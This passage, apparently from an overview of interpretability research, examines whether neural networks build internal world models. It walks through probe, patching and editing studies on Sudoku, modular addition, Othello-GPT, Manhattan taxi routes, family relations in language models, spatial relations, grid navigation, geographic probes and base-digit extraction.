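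The network's vectors for individual squares also showed some spatial structure. Squares that were close together in the maze had vectors that were close together, but this pattern did not hold over longer distances. The input provides strong evidence of which squares are near each other, since it lists every open passage as a pair of adjacent squares.

### Rows, columns and boxes in Sudoku

In Othello and the mazes, researchers looked for one fact per square or wall because that is how people draw the problem. Sudoku tests whether networks also represent a problem the way people draw it. The grid has 81 cells, but the rules apply to its nine rows, nine columns and nine three-by-three boxes, each of which must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once.

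In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on the steps a conventional solving program took on 2.7 million puzzles. The transformer writes out a solution one placement at a time, whereas hierarchical reasoning models repeatedly refine a whole grid. It completely solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles. They probed its activations at the end of the clues, before it had placed any digit.

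| What the linear probes predict | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The digit in each cell | 81 | 0.8 |
| Which digits could still go in each cell | 729 | 1.0 |
| Which digits each row, column and box already contains | 243 | 1.0 |

The low score for individual cells makes sense if the network mainly keeps track of which digits are in each row, column and box. Suppose one grid has 5s in row 1, column 1 and row 2, column 4, and a second has them in row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 1. In both grids, the 5s occupy the same two rows, columns and boxes, so the 243 facts about rows, columns and boxes cannot distinguish them. Those facts are still enough to determine where the next 5 can go, because the same squares are ruled out in both grids.

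The probes for candidate digits were just as accurate, so the network does hold some information about individual cells. The directions these candidate probes use are better evidence that it represents rows, columns and boxes. Suppose the direction for "5 is possible in this cell" is the sum of three unrelated directions of equal length, one each for the cell's row, column and box. Two cells would then have a cosine similarity of 1/3 if they share only a row, and 2/3 if they share a row and a box (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65, and close to 0 for cells that share nothing.

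This is less impressive than reconstructing an Othello board, because a linear readout could get all three kinds of fact directly from the clues. For example, a row contains a 5 if one of nine possible clues is on the list, so the readout only has to add up nine entries. The result shows that the network keeps the facts the next move depends on in a vector of 576 numbers, fewer than the 729 possible placements.

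To test whether the network uses these facts, Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the row, column and box directions on 300 grids to indicate that the digit about to be placed was already there. At the fourth layer, the edit lowered the score for that placement by about 25 points, from an average of 16.8, and the network almost always chose another placement. But the same edit at the earliest layer, where the representation has not yet formed, also changed the choice in 98.7% of cases, with a drop of 14 points. A changed choice is therefore weak evidence by itself. The larger drop in the middle layers is stronger evidence, and so is the fact that roughly three quarters of the new choices there were valid placements on the original grid.

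Kniazev and Fijalkow found neurons (single units within a layer) in the last layer that come even closer to encoding an answer. Each of these 91 neurons becomes active when exactly one digit remains possible in a particular cell, and every cell has at least one such neuron. In 98.77% of these cases, the network already ranks the right digit first among the cell's nine by that stage. The neuron then raises the scores of all nine digits by about the same amount, which puts this cell ahead of other cells without changing the order of its digits.

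Kniazev and Fijalkow tested this on 1,000 grids with two forced moves each. When they disabled the neuron for the cell that the network was about to fill, the probability of that move fell by 0.59 on average, while the score for the other forced move rose slightly. A single number in the network thus indicates that a cell has only one remaining possibility, which a person would have to work out by checking up to 20 other cells for each candidate.

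### Adding on a circle

Modular addition is easier when numbers are represented as positions on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 7 plus 8 is 15, which is 3. Each hour is 30° of the circle, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. These angles add up to 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, the position of 3. There is no need to divide by 12 or check whether the sum has passed it, because a full turn returns to the same position.

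A network cannot add angles directly, but it can hold each number as a point on a circle, given by the cosine and sine of its angle. Two formulas from school trigonometry then give the point for the sum:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 7 and 8, the first gives 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which is the point (0, 1), at 90°. The network can score each possible answer by multiplying this point's coordinates by the answer's and adding the two products, which is a linear readout. The answer at the same angle gets the highest score, 1. Before the coordinates of the two input points were multiplied together, no linear readout of those points could find the sum. Exclusive-or is the same problem on a clock with two hours.

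With one circle, a small error can change the answer, because the correct number scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. In the example, 3 scores 1, but 2 and 4 both score 0.87. With more numbers on the circle, the scores are even closer. A second circle, on which each hour is 150° instead of 30°, separates them. Here 7 is at 330° and 8 is at 120°, and their sum is again 90°, which is also the position of 3 on this circle, while 2 and 4 are each 150° away from it.

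| Possible answer | Score with 30° steps | Score with 150° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads the next best by 1, up from 0.13. Each step size is called a frequency, and adding more frequencies can widen the lead further.

Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that a trained network does this. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), they trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is addition on a clock with 113 hours. The network saw less than a third of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right. It placed the numbers on circles with five main frequencies, and its scores for the possible answers closely matched the sum of cosines that the trigonometric method predicts. Removing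 any of the five frequencies hurt performance, but removing other frequencies did not.

Later that year, Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and Jacob Andreas showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can use the same circles in a different method. The paper calls the earlier method the "clock" and this one the "pizza". The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. The midpoint of 7 and 8 is near the rim, at 225°. The midpoint of 4 and 11, which also add up to 3, is much closer to the centre, at 45°. These two points are on opposite halves of the same diameter, and the midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 3 are on that diameter too. Each answer has its own diameter, so the network only has to identify the midpoint's diameter, as if locating the point on a sliced pizza.

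The pizza method fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 5 and 11, for example, is the centre of the circle, where all the diameters meet. Numbers that are nearly opposite give a weak signal, so a pizza network needs several frequencies, some of which give a strong signal when others are weak. In a clock network, the signal does not depend on the distance between the numbers. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two methods apart. They found that small changes to a network's design or starting weights could change which method it learned, and that some networks ran several methods in parallel. We therefore cannot tell how a network adds numbers just from a probe that finds them on a circle.

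### Is the Othello board a collection of local rules?

The modular addition networks use a method that researchers can write down in a few lines. Othello-GPT seems to work differently. In mid-2024, a group of student researchers in a training programme set up by Nanda studied how it works out the board, and concluded that it relies on many separate rules, each about a small part of the board. Mitchell describes two of them. One neuron applies the rule that if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. Another marks B4 as empty if B4 does not appear before A4 in the list of moves. The rules are sometimes wrong and sometimes contradict each other, but together they almost always produce the right board.

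Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' movements with a growing set of circles upon circles. In her view, a proper model should also be efficient to use and carry over to new situations, such as Othello on a ten-by-ten board, unlike a collection of rules about particular squares.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. The tree uses a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to predict how active the neuron will be. In layer 5, trees with at most four questions in a row accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect that a certain move is legal along a certain line.

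Singh and colleagues then disabled the neurons that matched one line through a square. For squares outside the middle of the board, the probability of moving there fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that line made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different line did. So the neurons do what their rules describe, but in most positions the network could still find the move without them.

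The rules that Singh and colleagues found in layer 5 depend on a readable board, so they aren't evidence against one. A neuron that detects a legal move along one diagonal is much like the unit for a single line of the magic square in the hypothetical network that plays number scrabble. Othello's rule can also be checked one line at a time, because a move is legal if it traps discs along at least one line.

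The objection has more force against how earlier layers construct the board, but the architecture may allow few alternatives. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, to update a board one move at a time. Othello-GPT has eight, so it must work out most of the board from all the moves at once, and a large set of overlapping rules may be close to the best way to do that. In any case, a representation can be easy to read even if producing it took a lot of work, just as the magic square is useful to players who don't know how it was found.

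Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, takes a position between the two sides. He argues that networks often capture real regularities but split their competence among fragments that are each reliable only locally. He calls this "fractured understanding". The practical question is how reliable these fragments remain outside the situations a network trained on.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

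Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, designed tests for this that use only a network's outputs. They first show that legal next moves can be poor evidence of a world model. For example, a version of Connect Four could have seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, with play continuing until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full, but it would keep no record of the board.

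Their tests therefore use longer continuations. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network accepts the continuations that are possible after one but not the other. The random Connect Four program fails the distinction test completely because it treats all positions alike.

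Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each route had a start, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "south-west". The turns the networks predicted were nearly always legal, and a probe could apparently recover the taxi's location. But the networks did badly on the new tests. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the routes that a network produced, it contained streets in physically impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Performance also broke down when they forced the taxi to make detours. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real map.

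Training data made a large difference in Othello. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa's group found that a network trained on random games treated different move sequences leading to the same board alike, while one trained on championship games did not. The championship network also produced mostly invalid games after a small share of its moves were replaced by other legal ones. Cao and colleagues suggest that a board can be almost perfectly decodable even when a network has mostly memorised sequences. But the board was not almost perfectly decodable in Li and colleagues' championship network, which had learned from about 110,000 games instead of 20 million. Their nonlinear probes were wrong on at least 9.4% of its squares.

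In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the most accurate taxi network, which had trained on random walks through the streets. For 99.6% of the intersections, they found a direction in the best layer's activations that detected the intersection with at least 90% accuracy on new rides. To test whether the network also represented the streets, they inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the network a turn, and measured which intersections' directions grew most. The correct next intersection's direction grew most for 76.6% of the streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

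The network also uses its map to choose turns. Beckmann and colleagues changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, then checked whether the network's next turn would lead from there to the destination. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, though one success is a lenient standard. A separate set of directions in the network's activations encodes the bearing of the destination. When they removed this set, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached a distant destination.

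They trace the failures to how the network tracks its position on this map. The directions representing more than 4,500 intersections overlap in a small part of the residual stream. If the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for another can become stronger than it, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not where the taxi is. This happens mostly when a long ride is still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely.

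Beckmann and colleagues also found that the compression test measures more than the network's map. They examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. A probe recovered the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they moved the destination further away but kept the routes the same, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, even though the position after the routes was still decodable. The test also picked up errors that the network made after those routes, while continuing a difficult ride.

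Vafa and colleagues' tests measure whether the whole network works well enough to produce coherent routes, which is what matters to someone who wants directions. The probes and edits measure whether the network contains a usable map. Beckmann and colleagues make a strong case that it does, at least when trained on random walks, and that a bad map drawn from a network's outputs is not evidence of a bad map inside. But their results also mean that a network with a faithful map may still navigate unreliably.

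### Orbits and new questions

A good representation should also make it easier to answer questions that the network was not trained on. Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. They then trained it further on a small amount of data about the forces acting on the planets. The formula that best described its force predictions was nonsensical, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas. If its representation had been organised around Newton's mechanics, it should have learned the law of gravitation quickly.

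This tests which patterns a network falls back on when it learns something new from few examples, not what a probe could recover from its activations. A network can predict a planet's next position without using force, by continuing the ellipse, as Kepler did before Newton explained the ellipse by a force. The failure is therefore good evidence that the network had not organised its activations around force, but it leaves open whether the shape of the orbit was easy to read from them.

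The same study found that networks trained on Othello tend to treat different boards alike if they allow the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the taxi network. For 91% of intersections, the direction was closer to the average for intersections with the same legal turns than to the average for any other group. Being close together in Manhattan also made intersections' directions similar, but less strongly. The network's map thus groups intersections more by their legal turns than by their location. This makes confusing two intersections less harmful, since a turn that is legal at one is often legal at the other.

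## Maps and relations that language models build from text

A network trained on taxi routes is trained on the same streets repeatedly and can store their layout in its weights. But a language model often has to answer questions about people and places that first appear in its prompt, so it has to organise them as it processes the text. For example, given that Alice has a daughter called Beth and Beth has a daughter called Carol, a capable model can infer that Alice is Carol's grandmother.

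A model could prepare for that question in two ways. It could give each person a position as it reads, for example by counting generations down from Alice, with Alice at 0, Beth at 1 and Carol at 2. The difference between two positions then gives the relation between any two people, so a question about Alice and Carol is as easy as one about Alice and Beth. Like the magic square in number scrabble, the positions make the answer easy to read off. Alternatively, the model could store the two stated links and combine them only when the question arrives, which adds a step to answering it.

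Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested which of these things language models do. (The term "cognitive map" comes from research on how animals find their way, which later focused on the hippocampus, a part of the brain.) They studied 11 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion weights, in 14 settings. Some were family trees and some were orderings, such as who is older or which building is further east. Others described genes that activate or repress each other, or variables that are equal. Each prompt stated two relations among three people or things and asked a question in one of the set forms, with "Unknown" allowed as an answer.

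In most settings, models with more than about ten billion weights reliably answered questions about relations that the prompt implied but did not state. They did just as well when the names were random three-letter strings, so they were not relying on what they had learned about particular names. The prompts asked for one-word answers, and Qin and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode, so the models had to combine the relations in their activations without writing out any steps.

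### Names and roles

Qin and colleagues used what they call mosaic experiments, a form of patching, to find out how a model stores a relation. They ran a model on two or more prompts and recorded its activations for the sentences that state the relations. They then combined pieces of these recordings into a new set of activations and held it fixed while the model read and answered a question. These experiments measure the model's own answers, so they detect only information that the model can use.

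In one experiment, the main prompt said that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and then, in a second sentence, that Beth has a daughter, Carol. A donor prompt said that Daisy has a daughter, Eve, who has a daughter, Fiona. Qin and colleagues replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve", in every layer. Gemma-3-27B, a model from Google, then treated Alice as Eve's mother. If the model had attached the fact "has mother Daisy" to Eve's name, that fact would have moved with the activations. The model also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, although the second sentence still said that Carol was Beth's. When Qin and colleagues asked who Alice's daughter was, the model divided its probability between Beth and Eve.

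These answers make sense if the activations represent an abstract family with three roles and attach a name to each role. The patch would then have put Eve in Beth's role and given her all of that role's relations. A model that had stored only the order of the words would have treated the patched prompt as "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol", in which Eve has no daughter. Qin and colleagues also swapped the signals that mark where the first two names appear in the text, and the answers hardly changed.

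Names and roles appear to combine by simple addition:

activation(name, role) ≈ f(name) + g(role)

To test this, Qin and colleagues recorded the models' activations for the same name in the first role in one prompt and in the last role in another. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels the name and leaves the difference between the roles. They added this difference to the first name in a new prompt and subtracted it from the last name. The models then answered as if the two people had changed places. This worked in most settings, but not for some of the orderings. Qin and colleagues suspect that the edit missed copies of the information held at later words in those prompts.

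### Links usually win over positions

Another mosaic experiment tested whether models track the links between relatives or their positions in the family. This time, in the donor prompt, Alice has a *mother*, Beth, and Beth has a daughter, Carol. The prompts specified that everyone was female, so Carol is Alice's sister. Both prompts have the same second sentence, that Beth has a daughter, Carol, but a model that counts generations would put Carol in a different position in each.

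| | Alice | Beth | Carol | Carol is Alice's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | granddaughter |
| Donor prompt | 0 | −1 | 0 | sister |

Qin and colleagues kept the main prompt's activations for Alice and Beth but replaced those for "has daughter Carol" with the donor's. If the model stores links, Carol should still be Alice's granddaughter, because both prompts contain the same link between Beth and Carol. If it stores positions, the donor activations give Carol position 0, so she should now be Alice's sister. Across models and settings, the answers generally matched the prediction for links.

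The main exceptions were in family trees. When Qin and colleagues swapped the two prompts, so that "has daughter Carol" came from the prompt where she is a granddaughter, Gemma-3-27B's answers followed the donor on two questions and the main prompt on a third. The patch also disrupted its answers about Beth and Carol, even though both prompts make them mother and daughter. Positions would explain this disruption, because the patch would put Beth at −1 and Carol at 2, three generations apart. If the patch carried over only a second copy of the link between Alice and Beth, that could explain why some answers followed the donor, but not why the answers about Beth and Carol were disrupted.

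Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, was an exception even with the original arrangement. In Qin and colleagues' plots, its activations at the word "daughter" in the second sentence depended on both stated relations, while those at "Carol" depended mainly on the latest one. Some models therefore seem to represent families both as links and as positions. Qin and colleagues do not know what determines which representation a model uses for a given question.

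In most of these cases, then, the model does not answer the grandmother question by reading a position it has already worked out. A probe might still decode "granddaughter" from the activations, even if the model does not use it and combines the links again. Two links are also easy to combine. Combining a chain of ten after the question arrives would take many more steps, so working out positions in advance might be more worthwhile.

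### One link, two separate lookups

Attention heads retrieve information from earlier words through pairs of vectors called keys and values. A word's key determines which later requests find it, and its value is the information they retrieve. A model that separates names from roles has to take three steps to answer "Who is Beth's mother?" It has to find Beth's role from her name, follow the link to her mother's role, and then find the name in that role. It needs names in the keys for the first step and in the values for the last.

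Qin and colleagues checked this by replacing selected keys and values with their averages over many prompts with different names, which removes the information about who is who. The models still answered correctly when names remained only in the keys of the earlier layers and the values of the later ones, but failed with the opposite arrangement. Gemma-3-27B could answer with names left in about 200 keys and values, roughly 1% of the total.

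They then replaced the values in this small set at "Alice" with the corresponding ones for Daisy. The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but it now named Daisy as Beth's mother, and no family tree allows both answers. On a drawn family tree, a single line between Alice and Beth shows both facts, and erasing it removes both. The model's representation works like a graph of links but isn't laid out like a drawing of one, because the model looks up each direction separately.

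The edit is strong evidence that the model uses these values, but the model may not need them, because it has spare copies of the information. At some stages of the search for the small set, Qin and colleagues separately tested the keys and values they had kept and those they had removed, and the model could answer correctly from either group.

### Above, below and behind

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) looked for a layout of physical space in a small Llama 3.2 model. They gave it sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly and did as well as nonlinear ones. This is weak evidence of a spatial model, because a probe can succeed by detecting a word such as "above" in the sentence.

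The geometry of the probes is more informative. In a real space, "left" points the opposite way from "right", and "above and left" is the sum of "above" and "left". Tehenan and colleagues reduced the activations to the three dimensions in which the relations differed most and found both patterns there. At layer 24, the two directions in each of the three pairs of opposites were within about 12° of exactly opposite. For diagonals in a plane, the sum of the two simple directions was on average 6° from the direction measured for the combined phrase.

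The fit was much worse in the full activations. "Left" and "right" were still within 16° of being opposite, but "in front" and "behind" were 84° off, so they were almost unrelated. The sums for the diagonals were off by 67° on average. The three-dimensional picture therefore describes a small part of what the model represents about these phrases.

Tehenan and colleagues also added each direction to the model's activations just before it answered a question about where an object was.

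| Direction added | Answers that matched it (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it is spread over several tokens, but this doesn't explain the failure for "behind", which is a single word. The successes are also ambiguous. Adding the direction for "left" might move the object in the model's internal space, or it might just make the word "left" more likely. To tell which, one could ask a question whose answer depends on the new position but isn't the word "left", such as which object is now furthest to the right.

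### A grid before and after reasoning

A grid contains more for a probe to recover than a single relation does. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, guide an agent across a grid to a goal one move at a time. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, with one token per square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like.

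Probes were trained to predict whether a given square on a grid was open or held a wall, the agent or the goal. Each probe received the square's coordinates and an activation from the end of the prompt, just before the model began its chain of thought. On 11-by-11 grids, a nonlinear probe was right for 75.7% of squares and a linear probe for 39.1%.

This comparison cannot establish Arghal and colleagues' conclusion that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. A linear probe can only add a contribution from the activation to one from the coordinates. If it scores the top left square higher than the bottom right square for "goal" on one grid, it does so by the same margin on every grid, wherever the goal is. To produce a different map for each grid, a probe has to multiply the activation by the coordinates, just as it needs the product xy to solve exclusive-or. Ivanitskiy and colleagues avoided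 this problem in their mazes by training a separate linear probe for each possible wall. We don't know how much of GPT-OSS-20B's grid a linear readout without this limitation could recover.

The nonlinear probe's maps usually marked the agent and the goal on the correct squares, but they also marked them on several surrounding squares and often left out walls. The probe's best single guess for the position of the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps from the right square, even on the largest grids.

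After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, but the next move became easier to decode. A small transformer trained to predict the model's moves from its activations got the next one right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. For runs of five or more moves, however, the activations from before reasoning gave better predictions. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations away from the layout of the grid and towards the next action. The model may also need the map less at that point, since it can use the chain of thought it has already written.

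The decoded maps help explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. This suggests the model sometimes plans sensibly with an inaccurate map. But overall, the moves were more accurate on the real grid (about 87% on average) than on the decoded map (82.5%), so the decoded map is an imperfect record of what the model acts on.

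Arghal and colleagues also patched in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they patched all layers at once, either at the tokens that spell out the grid or at the token just before the move. Patching single layers at the end of the prompt, where the probes had found the map, had no effect. The model may therefore read the grid again from the original tokens when it chooses a move, instead of using the summary that the probes decoded.

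### Numbers on a coil and a curve

Quantities can have a spatial layout too. Small networks trained on modular addition place numbers on circles, but ordinary numbers keep growing instead of returning to their starting point. A helix, the shape of a coiled spring, can represent both the repeating pattern and the growth. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described a helix that language models use for addition. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI systems, cites their paper among several studies of number representations in its overview *The World Inside Neural Networks*.

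A helix could help a network with addition. If each turn of the coil holds ten numbers, the angle gives a number's last digit and the height gives its approximate size. To add 27 and 35, a network could add the angles to find that the answer ends in 2, as on a clock with ten hours. If it could read each height only to within 2, the sum of the heights would put the answer between 58 and 66, and the only number in that range ending in 2 is 62. Finding a coil isn't enough to identify the method, though, because networks can use the same circles for either the clock or the pizza method.

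According to Goodfire, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a smooth curve that represents how many characters a line of text contains so far. A model needs a count like this to continue a document whose lines all break at about the same width. On a suitable curve, a linear readout can give its highest total at 40 characters and lower totals on both sides, so a threshold can pick out the lines with about 40. If the counts lay along a straight line, the total would steadily rise or fall as the count grew, so a threshold could only separate short lines from long ones.

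The disadvantage of a curved representation is that it is harder to change. Goodfire demonstrated this with a small network that predicts the next picture of a car in a valley from the current picture and a push to the left or right. The activations for different positions of the car formed a curved string. When the researchers moved an activation along this string, the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly over the hills. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the string, the picture became garbled or the car suddenly jumped. Straight-line steering can therefore fail even if the network uses the quantity that researchers are trying to change.

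### The places and dates of real things

Language models also hold information about real places and people from their training. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes could recover the approximate locations of places from the activations of Llama-2 models. Other probes recovered when historical figures died and when artworks and news headlines appeared. Gurnee and Tegmark saw this as evidence that the models had learned "the basic ingredients of a world model".

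But places near each other tend to appear in similar texts, and so do people from the same century. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much of the result this similarity could explain. He used static word vectors, which represent a word the same way in every sentence. Older programs compute them from counts or predictions of which words occur near each other. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, then fitted the same kind of probe to the same places and people that Gurnee and Tegmark had used.

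Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard had already found in 2021 that three early language models were no better than static vectors at predicting where cities are. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that this test used small models and only a few hundred cities. Barenholtz's test covered almost 40,000 places and more than 37,000 historical figures. It also included Llama-2-7B, for which he closely reproduced the published results.

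Averaged word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.87 and 0.78 for Llama-2-7B. An average of word vectors cannot distinguish two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also tested Wikipedia-trained vectors that give each article its own entry. The table shows results for the places and people with an entry.

| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Typical error (km) | R², year of death | Typical error (years) |
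|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors come close to Llama-2-7B on dates and match Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model, on the R² for coordinates. However, R² gives large errors a lot of weight, and Pythia places most locations much more precisely, with a median error less than half that of the article vectors. The article vectors also have two advantages in this comparison, because each one is already matched to the place or person a name refers to, and because they come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the test data.

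Barenholtz found that the better scores came mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Always guessing the average location for a place's country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, Llama-2-7B's predictions correlated only weakly with the true locations, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. The word vectors' correlations were close to zero.

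How close a place name is to other words can indicate the place's country or region without any map. Barenholtz found that names of places further east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of places further west were closer to the names of American universities. Closeness to an individual word had a correlation of up to 0.45 with a coordinate.

A further analysis suggests that Llama-2-7B's activations contain more information about locations within countries than these figures indicate. A probe trained to reduce errors across the whole world does so mostly by getting the country right. When Barenholtz removed the information about countries from the activations and trained a new probe on the rest, its correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Removing whatever the static vectors could also predict lowered them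 to 0.46 and 0.39. The activations therefore contain some geographic information within countries that a linear readout of the static vectors does not account for.

Barenholtz also trained the probes with one continent left out at a time, then tested them on that continent. With every kind of vector, including Llama-2-7B's activations, the predictions were worse than guessing the average. If the model stored latitude and longitude along two straight directions that held everywhere, the probes should have worked on the missing continent. The model could still use a curved layout, because a linear probe fitted to one part of a curve can predict badly on another.

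Claims about models' representations of feelings face the same difficulty. Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg (2026) reported a direction in 25 language models that separates descriptions of pain, such as a knife cutting a finger, from closely matched sentences. Barenholtz measured how often such directions rank a random pain sentence above a random control. The rate was 85% to 88% for static vectors and 91% to 100% for the language models. Static vectors did much worse (66% to 71%) when the controls described intense pleasant experiences, which all the language models could distinguish from pain.

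Another 2026 study, by Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues, found directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. To show that these represented more than words, the researchers used stories that never named the emotion. Barenholtz tested static word vectors on similar stories, since the originals were not public. This method identified the right emotion out of 12 in 41% to 51% of cases, compared with about 8% by chance. A story about grief contains many other words common in writing about grief, so removing the word "grief" is a weak control.

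The statistics of which words occur together thus already contain much of what probes decode about places, dates and feelings. Barenholtz's results mean that decoding accuracy alone is poor evidence that a model has gone beyond those associations. They don't show that language models lack a map, and he doesn't claim that they do. A map built from word associations can still be easy to read and useful to the model.

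The same explanation cannot account for how models handle Alice, Beth and Carol, because averaging discards word order. "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Alice" have the same average, although they mean opposite things. Static vectors also cannot reproduce the effects of editing a working network, such as the false memory about Daisy or the changed discs in Othello-GPT.

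## Cases where information can be decoded but the network does not use it

In some networks, researchers have decoded a quantity and then found that changing it makes almost no difference to the output. Some latent visual tokens, vectors that certain models generate in place of words to carry image content, also have little effect on the answer. By contrast, when researchers edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, its moves changed to fit the new board, so the network was using what the probes had found. An edit that has little effect can mean that the network does not use the information, but it can also mean that the researchers changed it in the wrong place or left another copy unchanged.

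### Digits in another base

In base 16, each digit is worth 16 times as much as the one to its right. The number 255 is 15 × 16 + 15, so both of its base-16 digits are 15. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find a single digit of this kind. The input gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, which counts from 0 at the right-hand end. The answer is

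digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean "round down", and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, N / B^D is 255/16, or about 15.9. This rounds down to 15, and 15 mod 16 is 15. For D = 0, the quotient is 255, and the remainder is again 15. For D = 2, the quotient is 255/256, which rounds down to 0 because the number has no third digit.

The formula suggests steps that a network might follow: compute the power B^D, divide, round down and take the remainder. Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer networks, which were right 99.83% of the time on combinations of numbers and bases not seen in training. Every step could be decoded with linear probes. At the token for D, the probes recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.50 for the quotient when a linear formula was applied directly to N, B and D. The final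 answer was easiest to decode late in the network, at the positions that produce the output (0.94).

But probes could decode much of the quotient before training. At the token for D, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained networks' R² and a perfect score. This token comes after those for N and B, so even random attention weights gather some information about all three there.

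To test whether the networks use the quotient, Darade and Thorat patched the path it would take to the answer. The output positions receive information from the token for D through attention. At every layer, the researchers replaced only this information with what the positions would have received if the token had come from another input, the donor. Each donor differed from the original input in only one of N, B and D, and had a different correct answer.

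| What differs in the donor | Answers matching the original (%) | Answers matching the donor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 99.84 |

Suppose the original input asks for digit 1 of 255 in base 16, and the donor asks for digit 1 of 100, which has a quotient of 6.25. If the output positions read the quotient from the token for D, the patch should change the answer from 15 to 6, but the answer stays at 15. A donor that asks for digit 2 of 255 does change the answer, to 0. The output positions therefore use this token for the requested digit position, but not for the quotient. The change to 0 also shows that the patch at D was strong enough to change an answer, which makes the failures for N and B more convincing.

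Blocking the same route in only some layers gave similar results. The networks were still 99.75% accurate when the output positions could not read from the token for D in the last six layers, where the quotient was still decodable. Accuracy fell to 35% when the block covered every layer except the first. Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention routes sufficient for the task. With about 28% of the possible connections, accuracy was still 93.4%. In this reduced network, information about N, B and D moved mostly along separate routes and was combined only at the output positions.

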